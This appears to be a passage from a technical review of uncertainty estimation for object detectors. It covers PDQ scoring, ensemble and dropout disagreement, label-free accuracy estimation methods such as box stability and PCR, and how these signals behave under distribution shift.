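Many papers on box uncertainty report probability-based detection quality (PDQ) as their main result. Roza and colleagues, for example, saw the benefit of better uncertainty estimates only in PDQ, because mAP ignores uncertainty. PDQ scores each matched object by

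q = √(spatial quality × label quality)

Label quality is the probability that the detector gives to the correct class. For spatial quality, the detector gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object, with intermediate values near uncertain edges. Spatial quality is high if the object's own pixels get high probabilities and background pixels get low ones. Lyu and colleagues give PDQ as the sum of q over all matched objects, divided by the total number of true positives, false positives and missed objects. Papers usually multiply it by 100.

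Spatial quality uses logarithms, so it heavily penalizes detectors that are certain and wrong. Suppose a box cuts off 5% of an object's pixels. If the detector gives those pixels a probability of zero, the logarithm is minus infinity and spatial quality is zero. If it gives them 0.5 and the other 95% a probability of 1, spatial quality is 0.5^0.05, or about 0.97, before any penalty for background. Almost any blur at the edges therefore scores better than none, even if it is the same for every box.

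Lyu and colleagues got their best results with this kind of blur. They tested two detectors, Hybrid Task Cascade (HTC) and Grid R-CNN, on simulated videos, and based the corner variances on box size rather than disagreement.

| Model | PDQ | PDQ with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| HTC | 22.77 | 22.82 |
| Grid R-CNN | 18.01 | 18.22 |
| Ensemble of both | 22.57 | 22.60 |

HTC alone scored higher than the ensemble. Dropout added at most 0.2 points, while shrinking every box by 10% instead of 5% added half a point. Since the spread didn't come from disagreement, these scores can't show whether disagreement tracks error. A detector can, however, reach a competitive PDQ without measuring disagreement.

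Keeping many doubtful boxes can also raise PDQ. When Lyu and colleagues raised the ensemble's confidence cut-off from 0.018 to 0.5, false positives fell from 112,689 to 10,277, but PDQ also fell, from 22.6 to 20.9, because the ensemble lost many correct boxes too. Their published averages reproduce these scores only if a low-confidence false positive counts for much less than one, so the extra false positives lowered PDQ only slightly.

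### GroupEnsemble and its PDQ results

In 2026, Yang and colleagues used PDQ as their main measure for GroupEnsemble, a way to get several sets of boxes from one DETR-type detector. The detector's decoder produces boxes from a fixed set of learned "queries", each used to find an object. The Group DETR training method gives the decoder several such sets to speed up learning, and engineers normally discard all but one after training. GroupEnsemble keeps five, which the decoder processes in parallel. A mask stops the sets from exchanging information, so each returns its own complete list of boxes.

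Yang and colleagues compared the five query sets with one ordinary set, with dropout, and with five separately trained decoders. They also tested a hybrid that combined the five query sets with dropout. The test data were Cityscapes, the same scenes with simulated fog that cuts visibility to 150 metres, and COCO. Each cell gives PDQ, calibration error (D-ECE) and mAP, in that order. Higher is better for PDQ and mAP, and lower is better for D-ECE.

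| Method | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 9.4 / 11.8 / 37.8 | 9.5 / 17.1 / 26.1 | 9.7 / 11.1 / 43.1 |
| Dropout, five samples | 18.9 / 10.9 / 38.5 | 17.7 / 14.6 / 26.4 | 17.4 / 10.4 / 43.2 |
| Five trained decoders | 19.3 / 9.8 / 38.8 | 17.5 / 12.1 / 26.4 | 19.1 / 9.2 / 43.8 |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 / 10.4 / 38.7 | 17.2 / 14.4 / 26.2 | 16.8 / 10.3 / 43.6 |
| Hybrid | 21.4 / 10.4 / 39.2 | 19.1 / 14.0 / 26.6 | 19.1 / 10.3 / 43.6 |

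The hybrid had the best PDQ on both street datasets and tied with the five decoders on COCO. Its latency was 18.4 milliseconds, compared with 53.4 for the five decoders and 10.7 for one model. The five decoders had the lowest calibration error on every dataset.

The five decoders that Yang and colleagues call a deep ensemble share one frozen encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into features. If the encoder loses the outline of a half-hidden person, every decoder works from the same poor features. Five complete detectors might disagree more, so the hybrid might not beat them even though it beat this ensemble.

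The rise in PDQ from 9.4 to around 19 is weak evidence that disagreement finds wrong boxes, because PDQ heavily penalizes the single model for giving no uncertainty about its box edges. A fairer baseline would give those edges a fixed uncertainty, as Lyu and colleagues did, and then measure how much the ensemble's own spread adds to the score.

Confidence scores also account for part of the gain. Scaling each merged box's confidence by the share of query sets that found the object raised GroupEnsemble's PDQ from 15.9 to 18.8, without changing the boxes or their spreads. This increase is larger than the difference between the hybrid and the five decoders.

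More query sets also raised PDQ, from 17.5 with three sets to 18.8 with five and 19.7 with nine, while mAP rose only from 38.3 to 38.8. Yang and colleagues attribute this to better variance estimates. That is plausible, but larger groups also change the confidence scores, and a higher PDQ doesn't prove that wrong boxes had a larger spread than right ones. They report no rank correlation or AUROC for the spread.

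PDQ seems to be less sensitive to fog than mAP is. In fog, the five decoders' mAP fell by 32%, from 38.8 to 26.4, but their PDQ fell by only 9%, from 19.3 to 17.5. These results don't show that the ensemble's uncertainty limited the drop, because the single model has no box uncertainty and its PDQ rose slightly, from 9.4 to 9.5, while its mAP fell by 31%. Calibration error rose for every method, from 9.8 to 12.1 for the five decoders and from 11.8 to 17.1 for the single model.

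### How much of the correlation is box size?

Since disagreement and localisation error both tend to be higher for small boxes, size alone can produce a strong correlation between them. For example, a set might contain four large boxes and four small ones, with every small box having more disagreement and more error than every large one. If the boxes ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 by disagreement within each group rank 2, 4, 1, 3 by error, the rank correlation is zero within each group but 0.76 across all eight boxes.

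That is close to the 0.78 in *RiO-DETRv2*, which breaks down results by how elongated objects are but not by size. The 0.78 may well reflect more than size, since the network's entropy could also respond to blur or occlusion, but we can't tell from that figure alone.

Box size affects how useful an uncertainty estimate is. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which dividing location uncertainty by box size made it more reliable, especially for small objects. IoU is relative to box size, so an uncertainty on the same scale should track it better. But part of the improvement may come from small boxes having lower IoU, and box size is available without running an ensemble.

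A fair test would therefore start with a model that predicts IoU from box size and confidence, then add disagreement and see whether R² rises. A simpler check would be to compute the correlation separately for small, medium and large boxes. The studies here report neither for an ensemble.

### Objects that no member finds

An object that every ensemble member misses has no merged box, so it can't affect a rank correlation, an AUROC or an R². PDQ and recall do count the miss. In *RiO-DETRv2*, the 114,229 matched boxes covered 92% of the objects in the test set. The other 8% had no box good enough to match, so they didn't affect the correlation of 0.78.

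This selection effect can also distort comparisons between methods. A better detector finds more hard objects, and its boxes for them are often poor, so its average error among matched boxes can rise. Lyu and colleagues' ensemble matched 2,907 more objects than HTC alone, but the average spatial quality of its matched boxes was slightly lower (0.464 against 0.472). To compare two signals fairly, an evaluator has to use the same objects for both and report separately how many objects each method missed.

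Discarding uncertain boxes creates further misses, because correct and false boxes overlap in their uncertainty. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that recall can only fall, since a cut-off removes boxes and never adds any. They also derive how selective it must be to avoid lowering the F1 score. If C, F and M are the numbers of correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects before the cut-off, then

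share of correct boxes lost × (C + F + M) ≤ share of false boxes removed × F

Suppose a detector has 800 correct boxes, 200 false ones and 200 missed objects. If an uncertainty cut-off removes half the false boxes, it improves the F1 score only if it removes no more than 66 of the correct ones (8.3%).

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues identified failures without an ensemble by combining learned location uncertainty with the entropy of the class probabilities. They set the cut-off to keep one type of error within a fixed limit. On three driving datasets, their method improved the rate at which the system recognised failures by 36% to 60% over conventional approaches.

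Lowering the initial confidence cut-off can recover some apparent misses. In the 2021 version of their study, Riedlinger and colleagues kept KITTI boxes with scores as low as 0.0001 and then re-ranked them. At around 1,100 false positives, ranking by the ordinary score missed more than 50 of the 1,152 pedestrians in the test images, while models using dropout or gradient signals missed almost none. The detector had already returned boxes for those pedestrians, but their scores were too low to distinguish them from false positives. Re-ranking can't recover a pedestrian for whom the detector returned no box at any score.

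## Can box agreement estimate accuracy on unlabelled images?

A team using a detector in a new city often has thousands of images from there but no labels. Before looking for individual wrong boxes, the team may just want to know whether the detector's mAP is closer to 40 or 20. Box agreement is more likely to be useful for estimating mAP than for finding wrong boxes, because mistakes in judging single boxes can cancel out over thousands of them.

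Automated model evaluation means estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled images. The methods tested on detectors so far use a single detector rather than an ensemble. They perturb the detector or its input, or compare the candidate boxes from one pass, then estimate accuracy from the average box agreement.

### Why averages can work when single boxes don't

Suppose a detector returns four boxes in each of three small datasets. The values below are made up, and the errors are in the same order as the disagreements.

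| Dataset | Disagreement of each box | Localisation error of each box | Average disagreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.05, 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rain | 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Night | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.45, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Within each dataset, disagreement does not help find bad boxes, because half of the boxes have a large error whether their disagreement is low or high. Across all twelve boxes, the correlation is only 0.10. But the three dataset averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1.

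The same thing happens with larger numbers. Let B be the variance, between datasets, of a difficulty that raises disagreement and error equally. Let W be the variance of everything else that affects each quantity, and assume that this remainder is unrelated from box to box. Then

correlation across single boxes = B / (B + W)

correlation across averages of n boxes = B / (B + W/n)

If W is nine times B, the correlation is 0.1 for single boxes and 0.99 for datasets of 900 boxes each.

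Averaging can't remove an error that all the boxes share. If that error is the same on every dataset, it doesn't affect the estimate, because researchers first fit a line from agreement to accuracy on labelled datasets, and the line accounts for any constant gap. Agreement roughly equalled accuracy for the classifiers of Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, but here it only has to keep the same relation to accuracy from one dataset to the next. If the new city has a type of truck for which the detector always draws the box too short, accuracy falls while agreement stays high, and collecting more images won't fix the estimate.

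### The box stability score

*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method of this kind for detectors. The detector processes each image twice, once normally and once with dropout in the backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features. For the paper's main detector, a RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, dropout worked best on vehicles when it switched off 15% of the feature values after two of the backbone's four stages.

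The Hungarian method then pairs the boxes from the two passes one to one, and the box stability score is the average overlap of the pairs over the whole dataset. The paper describes this overlap as IoU, but its formula averages a loss based on generalised IoU, a variant that also reflects how far apart two boxes are when they don't overlap. If one pass returns more boxes than the other, the surplus boxes stay unpaired and don't affect the score, so losing a pedestrian's box under dropout may not change it.

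The last step is a straight line:

estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × stability score

To find w₀ and w₁, the team needed many labelled datasets of varying difficulty, so they made 50 altered versions of each of ten vehicle datasets. Each version used 250 images and three random changes, such as rotation or adjusted brightness or sharpness. They fitted the line to the 450 versions of nine datasets, used it to estimate the mAP of the tenth in its original form, and repeated this for each dataset.

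Across the altered datasets, the R² between the stability score and mAP was above 0.94. The estimates for the ten original datasets were off by 2.25 mAP points on average, compared with 4.46 for the next best method, which uses the share of boxes above a learned confidence threshold.

The detector's true mAP on the ten datasets ranged from 25.2 to 41.2. Guessing each dataset's mAP as the average of the other nine, without using the images, would give an average error of 5.0 points. The stability score more than halves that error, but the confidence method barely improves on it. The stability score had less of an advantage on nine pedestrian datasets, where its average error was 3.29 points, against 3.42 for a method based on the entropy of the class probabilities. The same kind of guess would be off by an average of 5.8 points on those datasets.

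The score needs few images; its error for vehicles stayed at around 2.5 points with more than about 50 test images. Its success depends more on the detector. When a Swin Transformer backbone replaced ResNet-50, the score's average error for RetinaNet rose to 4.69 points, compared with 3.44 for the confidence method. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that transformer backbones may react less to dropout.

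They also tested the score on single images and boxes, where they call the correlation "a little weak". For boxes on COCO, its R² with true IoU was 0.72, compared with more than 0.93 across datasets. An R² of 0.72 is not bad for single boxes, and the confidence score reached only 0.49. But for each measure they kept only the boxes that scored above 0.5 on it, so the 0.72 and 0.49 come from different sets of boxes, and both leave out the boxes that look least reliable.

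The other limit concerns very poor detectors. The researchers saw the strong correlation when mAP was above roughly 15, and they warn that it may fail when mAP is as low as 1 or 2. At that level the detector misses so many objects that few boxes are left to compare. A team using a detector in a new city would want a clear warning in this case.

### A line fitted on corrupted images

Yoo and colleagues argue that the altered datasets used to fit the line cover too narrow a range of mAP values, and that changes such as solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, produce images unlike anything a camera would record. They built a second collection with ten kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. Its mAP values run from near 0 to about 40.

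They then compared the stability score with their own method, Prediction Consistency and Reliability (PCR). The table gives the average error for vehicles, in mAP points. The column headings name the images used to fit the line, but the ten test datasets were always unaltered.

| Detector and backbone | Stability, augmented | Stability, corrupted | PCR, augmented | PCR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
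| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.11 | 13.50 | 2.99 | 6.57 |
| RetinaNet, Swin | 7.69 | 5.18 | 3.82 | 4.26 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.33 | 10.32 | 3.98 | 7.23 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 5.57 | 6.85 | 3.36 | 4.70 |

Corrupted fitting images raised the stability score's error from 3.11 to 13.50 points on RetinaNet with ResNet-50, the detector on which the score had done best. With a Swin backbone, the error fell from 7.69 to 5.18. So changing the fitting images can improve the estimate for one detector and make it much worse for another, and a team can't know which will happen without labels.

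The results for each dataset suggest that the stability score went wrong with ResNet-50 because its estimates barely changed between datasets. Yoo and colleagues report only the size of each error, but the errors are almost certainly underestimates, since overestimates would put the estimated mAP above 60 for three of the datasets. If so, the estimates ranged only from 18.6 to 21.5, while the true values ranged from 26.2 to 42.4. The fitted line was then nearly flat and gave roughly the average mAP of the corrupted images for every dataset.

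PCR halved this error to 6.57 points, but that is still large. For the same detector, guessing the average mAP of the other nine original datasets would be off by only 4.9 points. The guess does well here because all ten test datasets are clean and similarly hard, and it would be useless in heavy fog. Still, a line fitted on badly damaged images may not work on ordinary ones. These figures don't cover test images that are themselves corrupted.

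Some of the gap between the two papers may come from the code. Yoo and colleagues found that the published settings for the stability score differed from those in the released code, so they modified the code to match the published results as closely as they could. Even on the augmented images, their version had an error of 7.69 points for RetinaNet with Swin, compared with 4.69 in the original paper.

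They also tested both scores at very low accuracy, using the worst 10% of images from each vehicle dataset. With the ordinary line fitted on corrupted images, the average error over the four detectors was 13.9 points for the stability score and 13.1 for PCR. A separate line, fitted only to datasets with an mAP below 5, reduced these errors to 6.7 and 5.6. But a team would have to know already that the detector is failing to choose that line.

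### When agreement goes with lower accuracy

PCR needs only one pass because it uses the candidate boxes that NMS would discard. It computes two quantities, called consistency and reliability, and fits mAP to both.

To measure consistency, the program draws the smallest rectangle that encloses all the candidates overlapping each final box. It then averages the IoU of the final box and this rectangle with the closeness of their centres. If the candidates are tightly packed, the rectangle is hardly larger than the final box, and consistency is high. The program gives this value almost full weight for boxes with confidence below 0.5 and almost none for those above.

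Yoo and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between how tightly candidate boxes cluster and mAP, although tight clustering might seem a good sign. They attribute this to low-confidence boxes, which often have no object under them. When many candidates crowd around such a spot, the detector is repeatedly placing a box where there is nothing, rather than making a stray error. A shadow that resembles a person could have this effect.

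Their formula leaves room for a simpler explanation. The program adds up the consistency of the low-confidence boxes but divides by the number of all final boxes:

consistency of an image ≈ share of low-confidence boxes × their average consistency

If an image has ten final boxes and every low-confidence box has a consistency of 0.8, the image scores 0.16 with two low-confidence boxes and 0.48 with six, although the candidate boxes agree equally well in both cases. Part of the negative correlation may therefore arise because detectors produce more low-confidence boxes on hard images. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to divide by the number of low-confidence boxes instead of all final boxes.

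Confidence matters for interpreting agreement, though. When the team counted the consistency of all boxes equally, the estimation error for RetinaNet with ResNet-50 rose from 6.64 to 8.24 points. The second quantity, reliability, measures the extent to which the candidates around high-confidence boxes also have high confidence. It correlates strongly and positively with mAP.

PCR and the stability score seem to measure different things, since Yoo and colleagues found little correlation between the stability score and PCR's consistency. Using both methods together reduced the average vehicle error on the corrupted collection to 5.15 points, from 5.69 for PCR alone and 8.96 for the stability score alone. PCR's advantage nearly disappeared when the detectors had to find several classes of object, with an average error of 7.75 points against 7.96 for the stability score. In that setting, the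 stability score did better than PCR with Swin backbones.

### Choosing between two detectors

A team that is about to replace a detector may only need to know whether the new one is better, without estimating its mAP. Manoharan and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS) for this comparison. Their program makes nine copies of an image with mild changes in brightness, contrast, blur, noise, sharpness and colour. None of the changes moves an object, so a stable detector should return the same boxes for every copy. For each box in one copy, the program finds the best overlap among the boxes in another copy, counts weak overlaps as zero, and averages over all pairs of copies. The detector with the higher score is supposed to be better on that image.

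They tested this on 1,000 KITTI images with two detectors trained on other photographs, a Faster R-CNN and a RetinaNet. They excluded 822 images as near ties because the detectors differed by 0.15 or less on CCS, the F1 score or both. On 166 of the remaining 178 images (93%), the same detector scored better on both measures.

Leaving out near ties is reasonable if the choice between the detectors hardly matters on those images. But an image also counted as a tie when F1 differed clearly and CCS didn't, so the comparison left out cases where CCS missed a real difference. The team chose 0.15 as the smallest margin at which most of the remaining disagreements had an understandable cause, such as missing ground truth. They had to look at the disagreements to choose that margin, which favours CCS.

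The reported rank correlations need similar care. Manoharan and colleagues say they removed both the near ties and the images on which the measures disagreed before examining the trend, so both measures favour the same detector on every remaining image. If each detector is favoured on half of these images, this agreement alone gives a rank correlation of about 0.75, even when the sizes of the differences are unrelated. The reported values were 0.85 for F1 and 0.75 for an image-level version of PDQ. If the team calculated them on the filtered images, the PDQ value is no higher than filtering alone would produce.

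Two other pairs of detectors gave similar results. CCS and F1 agreed on 98% of the images considered when the pair was a Faster R-CNN trained for only 2 epochs and an SSD trained for 250. They agreed on 95% for two versions of RetinaNet. Agreement fell to 92% and 88% when the team replaced F1 with a measure that combines the localisation errors of matched boxes with a fixed penalty for each unmatched box.

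A simplified case shows why the score might follow accuracy. Suppose an image has one object, and each copy independently produces a perfect box with probability p and no box otherwise. Boxes from two copies then overlap only if both copies produce the perfect box, which happens with probability p². The expected score is 0.81 for a detector with p = 0.9 and 0.36 for one with p = 0.6, so the more accurate detector tends to score higher.

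But this case assumes that every box is either perfect or absent, which excludes the errors that matter most here. A real detector can place a box 5 pixels too far to the right in all nine copies and still get a full score for it. Real copies also aren't independent, because they show the same scene to the same network. CCS can reflect how often a detector finds an object, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the box is in the right place.

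Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, tested the box stability score on a related problem, choosing the best training checkpoint without labels. The detectors were trained to adapt from labelled images to unlabelled ones of another kind, for example from photographs to clip art or from clear weather to fog. Accuracy can fall if such training runs too long. In one case, mAP peaked at 47.8 and had dropped to 42.0 by the last checkpoint.

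| How the checkpoint was chosen | Average mAP over 12 training runs |
|---|---|
| Highest box stability score | 38.92 |
| Always the last checkpoint | 39.27 |
| Agreement of boxes and classes after small random changes to the weights | 41.74 |
| Their full method | 42.52 |
| Best checkpoint, chosen with labels | 43.39 |

Choosing a checkpoint by box stability was slightly worse than always taking the last one. The team also compared versions of one detector, and the correlation between stability and mAP was 0.66 when they varied one training setting and 0.02 when they varied another.

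These results don't contradict the R² of 0.94, which describes one fixed detector across many datasets. Harder images tend to lower both its stability and its accuracy. Two detectors run on the same images can differ in stability for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the clip-art run that Yu, Deng and colleagues plotted, the earlier label-free scores kept rising during training as the detector became more consistent, while its mAP fell.

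Agreement still helped for the method in the third row of the table, which also uses a single perturbed detector. It counts changes in the class probabilities as well as in the boxes, and it perturbs the weights instead of the features. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences made it work better. The full method also measures how well each class's features match between the labelled and unlabelled images.

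### From one perturbed detector to an ensemble

A team can easily apply the procedure to an ensemble by matching the members' boxes, averaging the pairwise IoU over a dataset and fitting a line that relates this average to mAP. The argument about averaging still applies. However, the team has to fit the line again on labelled datasets instead of using the published coefficients, because the amount by which five separately trained detectors differ is unrelated to a dropout rate of 15%. If the members are late checkpoints, the learning rate affects how much their boxes differ, so each new training run may need its own line.

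An ensemble might give better estimates than dropout, because separately trained members can fail in different ways on unfamiliar images. None of these studies tested this on detectors, and the evidence on separately trained networks comes from classification.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that uses several networks, labelled familiar images and unlabelled new ones. For each pair of networks, researchers plot agreement on the new images against agreement on the familiar ones. If the points lie on a line, the networks' accuracies usually lie on nearly the same line. For example, if agreement falls from 0.90 on familiar images to 0.70 on new ones for one pair, and from 0.80 to 0.55 for another, the line through these points has a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −0.65. A network that is right on 85% of the familiar images should then be right on about 62.5% of the new ones.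 The plot also provides a partial check, since scattered points are a reason not to trust the estimate. The paper reports the pattern across many networks and datasets but doesn't claim that it is universal.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, found clear exceptions. They compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy. The agreement method was among the best overall, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.99 on small photographs with artificial corruptions. But the correlation was −0.64 on tissue slides from a different hospital and −0.53 on chest X-rays of ill women, a group the models handled badly. In those two cases, choosing the model with the best predicted accuracy would have tended to select a worse one.

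For groups such as the X-ray patients, Yu, Li and colleagues point to shortcuts in the training data. Their example is a set of portraits in which most people with blond hair are women. Classifiers trained on these portraits confidently label blond men as not blond. Networks that learn the same shortcut will agree on the wrong label for those men. Detectors could learn similar shortcuts, for instance by relying on the road beneath a car to find its lower edge.

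Kirsch and Gal show that the proof linking disagreement to error does not depend on having several networks and applies equally to a single well-calibrated classifier. Training more members separately therefore improves the estimate only if it improves calibration on the new images.

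## Does the signal hold when the images change?

A detector trained on images of streets in clear daylight may have to work in fog, in another country, or on a road with a deer in it. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use.

Disagreement could remain useful under shift in three senses. It could rise when the images become harder. It could rise in step with error, so that a cut-off chosen on old images still works on new ones. Or it could still rank boxes correctly within the new images. None of these guarantees the others. If fog added 0.1 to the disagreement of every box, average disagreement would rise and the ranking would stay the same, but a cut-off set on clear days would flag too many boxes.

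### Three kinds of change

| Change | What disagreement should do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded images (fog, noise, blur) | Rise as edges become harder to place | Every member loses the object, which leaves no boxes to compare |
| New places or styles (another city, a drawing) | Rise for objects that look unlike those in training | Members share a habit from training and agree on the same wrong edge |
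| Objects of unknown classes (an animal that was not in the training set) | Mark the box as doubtful | Every member takes the object for the same known class |

A cut-off set on old images can stop fitting in all three cases.

Box disagreement is especially likely to miss errors on unknown classes. A sheep in a field has as clear an outline as a cow, so five ensemble members that were not trained on sheep may draw nearly identical, accurate boxes around it and label them all "cow". Class probabilities are more likely than box coordinates to reveal this error.

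### Learned box variances on unfamiliar images

*Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (Harakeh and Waslander, 2021) tested box uncertainty under shift with single networks instead of ensembles. Harakeh and Waslander extended DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN so that each network returns a Gaussian distribution over a box's corner coordinates. The network learns the width of this distribution from its errors in training.

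They compared three training objectives for this output. The first was the logarithmic rule, the usual choice in earlier work. It penalizes a distribution that is too narrow much more than one that is too wide. The second, the energy score, does the opposite:

ES = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

Here z is the ground-truth box and z₁ to z_M are random draws from the predicted distribution. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the truth. The second subtracts half the average distance between draws, so a narrower distribution doesn't automatically score better. The third objective, direct moment matching, pulls the predicted covariance towards the squared error of each training box.

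The choice of scoring rule mattered most for DETR. With the logarithmic rule, it predicted wide distributions for both good and bad boxes. Its mAP on COCO was 37.1, compared with 40.0 with the energy score, and the calibration error of its box distributions was 0.051, compared with 0.007. RetinaNet showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and Faster R-CNN showed almost none.

The ranking of the objectives also depended on the scoring rule used for testing. Moment matching gave the narrowest distributions, which did about as well as the others on the energy score but much worse on the logarithmic rule. Harakeh and Waslander therefore recommend testing with both rules and scoring correct boxes, misplaced boxes and false positives separately.

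All nine combinations of detector and objective were trained on COCO. The test sets were COCO's validation images, three copies of those images with 18 kinds of corruption at increasing strength, OpenImages photographs with the same categories as COCO, and OpenImages photographs with none of those categories. Both the class and the box distributions were worse on the shifted images. For all three objectives, the entropy of the box distributions among false positives was lowest on the original COCO images, higher on the shifted images and highest on the photographs with no COCO categories.

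Harakeh and Waslander conclude that learned variances reliably capture shift. Their result is good evidence that box uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images, but they compare whole sets of false positives, so it doesn't show whether the most uncertain boxes within a shifted set are the worst.

### Why large errors are the hard case

RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN learn to refine only candidate boxes that already overlap an object well. In Harakeh and Waslander's measurements, these training boxes mostly had an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9 with the ground truth. A network learns how large its errors tend to be only from the boxes it is trained to correct, so if none of them has an IoU of 0.2, training does not constrain its predicted uncertainty for such a box.

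The effect was visible on COCO itself. Entropy fell as boxes improved between IoUs of 0.5 and about 0.9, as it should, but it rose as boxes improved below 0.5 and above 0.9. Because of the rise below 0.5, the worst boxes looked more certain than mediocre ones. DETR's entropy fell steadily as boxes improved. Its one-to-one pairing assigns each object a prediction even when the overlap is poor, so it trains on the whole range of IoUs.

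Uncertainty estimates trained to match the size of past errors are least reliable for badly placed boxes, and shifted images produce more of these boxes. An ensemble's spread isn't trained this way, so it doesn't have this particular weakness. But the members of a Faster R-CNN ensemble are all trained on the same narrow range of boxes. Given a poor candidate box, they may correct it in different directions, which would be a useful warning, or they may all make the same bad correction.

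### Uncertainty rises more slowly than accuracy falls

Müller and colleagues tested three ways to get several predictions from one network, on COCO and on COCO-O, a set with the same classes in bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Their own method, Monte Carlo stochastic depth, skips whole blocks of layers at random. In many networks, each block adds a correction F(x) to its input x. With stochastic depth, the block's output is

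x + (b/p) × F(x)

where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p keeps the average output the same as with every block active. The comparison methods were ordinary dropout and DropBlock, which removes patches of the feature maps.

The table gives the selected setting for each method on COCO. Each cell shows mAP (0 to 1), calibration error and AUARC, which reflects how well uncertainty ranks the boxes. Lower is better for calibration error, and higher is better for the other two.

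| Detector | Dropout | DropBlock | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 / 0.213 / 0.680 | 0.258 / 0.200 / 0.653 | 0.266 / 0.247 / 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.505 / 0.060 / 0.668 | 0.473 / 0.063 / 0.771 | 0.496 / 0.035 / 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.484 / 0.088 / 0.726 | 0.420 / 0.077 / 0.813 | 0.463 / 0.073 / 0.784 |

Dropout had the highest mAP with every detector, but stochastic depth had a higher AUARC than dropout. Part of this AUARC advantage may come from the confidence cut-off, which was higher for stochastic depth with the first two detectors. A higher cut-off removes false boxes before the ranking, which raises AUARC. The comparison is fairer for RT-DETRx, where all three methods used a cut-off of 0.5.

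For COCO-O, Müller and colleagues report mAP and entropy but neither calibration error nor AUARC, so their results don't show how far ranking quality fell. The entropy is computed from the class probabilities, averaged over passes, and doesn't involve the boxes' coordinates. The next table shows stochastic depth on four of the six styles. Each cell gives mAP and the change in average entropy relative to COCO. The mAP values for COCO differ slightly from those above, presumably because the settings were different.

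| Detector | COCO | Bad weather | Paintings | Sketches | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.266 | 0.161 / +46% | 0.147 / +70% | 0.059 / +72% | 0.054 / +113% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.491 | 0.407 / +9% | 0.376 / +12% | 0.194 / +13% | 0.148 / +21% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.437 | 0.380 / +3% | 0.395 / +8% | 0.200 / +13% | 0.135 / +33% |

Entropy rose on every style, and the results for dropout were very similar. But the size of the rise was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. YOLOv8x's mAP was about half as high on sketches as on paintings, while its entropy was almost the same. On tattoos, its mAP fell by 70% but its entropy rose by only 21%. RT-DETRx was more accurate on paintings than in bad weather, but its entropy was also higher on paintings.

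Percentage changes in two different quantities don't have to match, and some of the weak response may come from how the team computed entropy. For YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, they computed a separate entropy for each of COCO's 80 classes and averaged them. RT-DETRx's average of 0.092 bits on COCO adds up to about 7.3 bits across all 80 classes, and a single class can contribute at most 1 bit. So most of the total must come from small leftover probabilities on many classes, which could hide a rise in the one or two classes that matter.

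The confidence cut-off probably hides more of the rise. An object that the detector barely recognises in a sketch may score below the cut-off and drop out of the average, leaving only the fairly certain boxes. Likewise, if fog removes the most doubtful boxes from the output, average box disagreement over the rest may hardly change while the detector misses more objects.

### When every member misses the object

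*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, tested five detectors as a car approached a stop sign. The detectors were two versions of YOLO, two of DETR and one RT-DETR, all trained on COCO. At each distance, the team computed the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence scores for the sign, counting scores below 0.20 as zero. They wanted the mean to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance.

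The simulations covered about 2,000 scenarios with different weather, light and obstructions. In clear conditions, the mean rose early and the standard deviation shrank as the car approached the sign. Fog and a low sun had the largest effect among the weather conditions. In one clear-weather case, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed 25.6 metres to stop, but the mean was still almost zero at that distance and passed 0.75 only within about 13.6 metres. The five scores differed widely over most of the distance in between.

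As conditions get worse, this measure rises only until about half the detectors fail, then falls while the error continues to grow. Suppose each of the five detectors gives the sign a score of either 0.9 or 0. The standard deviation is 0 when all five see the sign, 0.36 when four do, 0.44 when three or two do, 0.36 when one does, and 0 when none do.

Vassilev and colleagues observed both sides of that peak with a real car, on two drives where a person partly blocked the stop sign. At 10 miles per hour, the mean briefly dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 and the standard deviation rose sharply, so the disagreement gave a warning. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors reported nothing from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, and the standard deviation was close to zero. The team calls this a systemic failure and identifies it by a low mean with a low standard deviation. They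 could recognise it because they knew the sign was there, but the five detectors would give the same output on a road without a stop sign.

Two drives are too few to show how common this is. But all five detectors missed the sign even though they had different designs, which probably made them more varied than five copies of one detector.

### A cut-off set on old images

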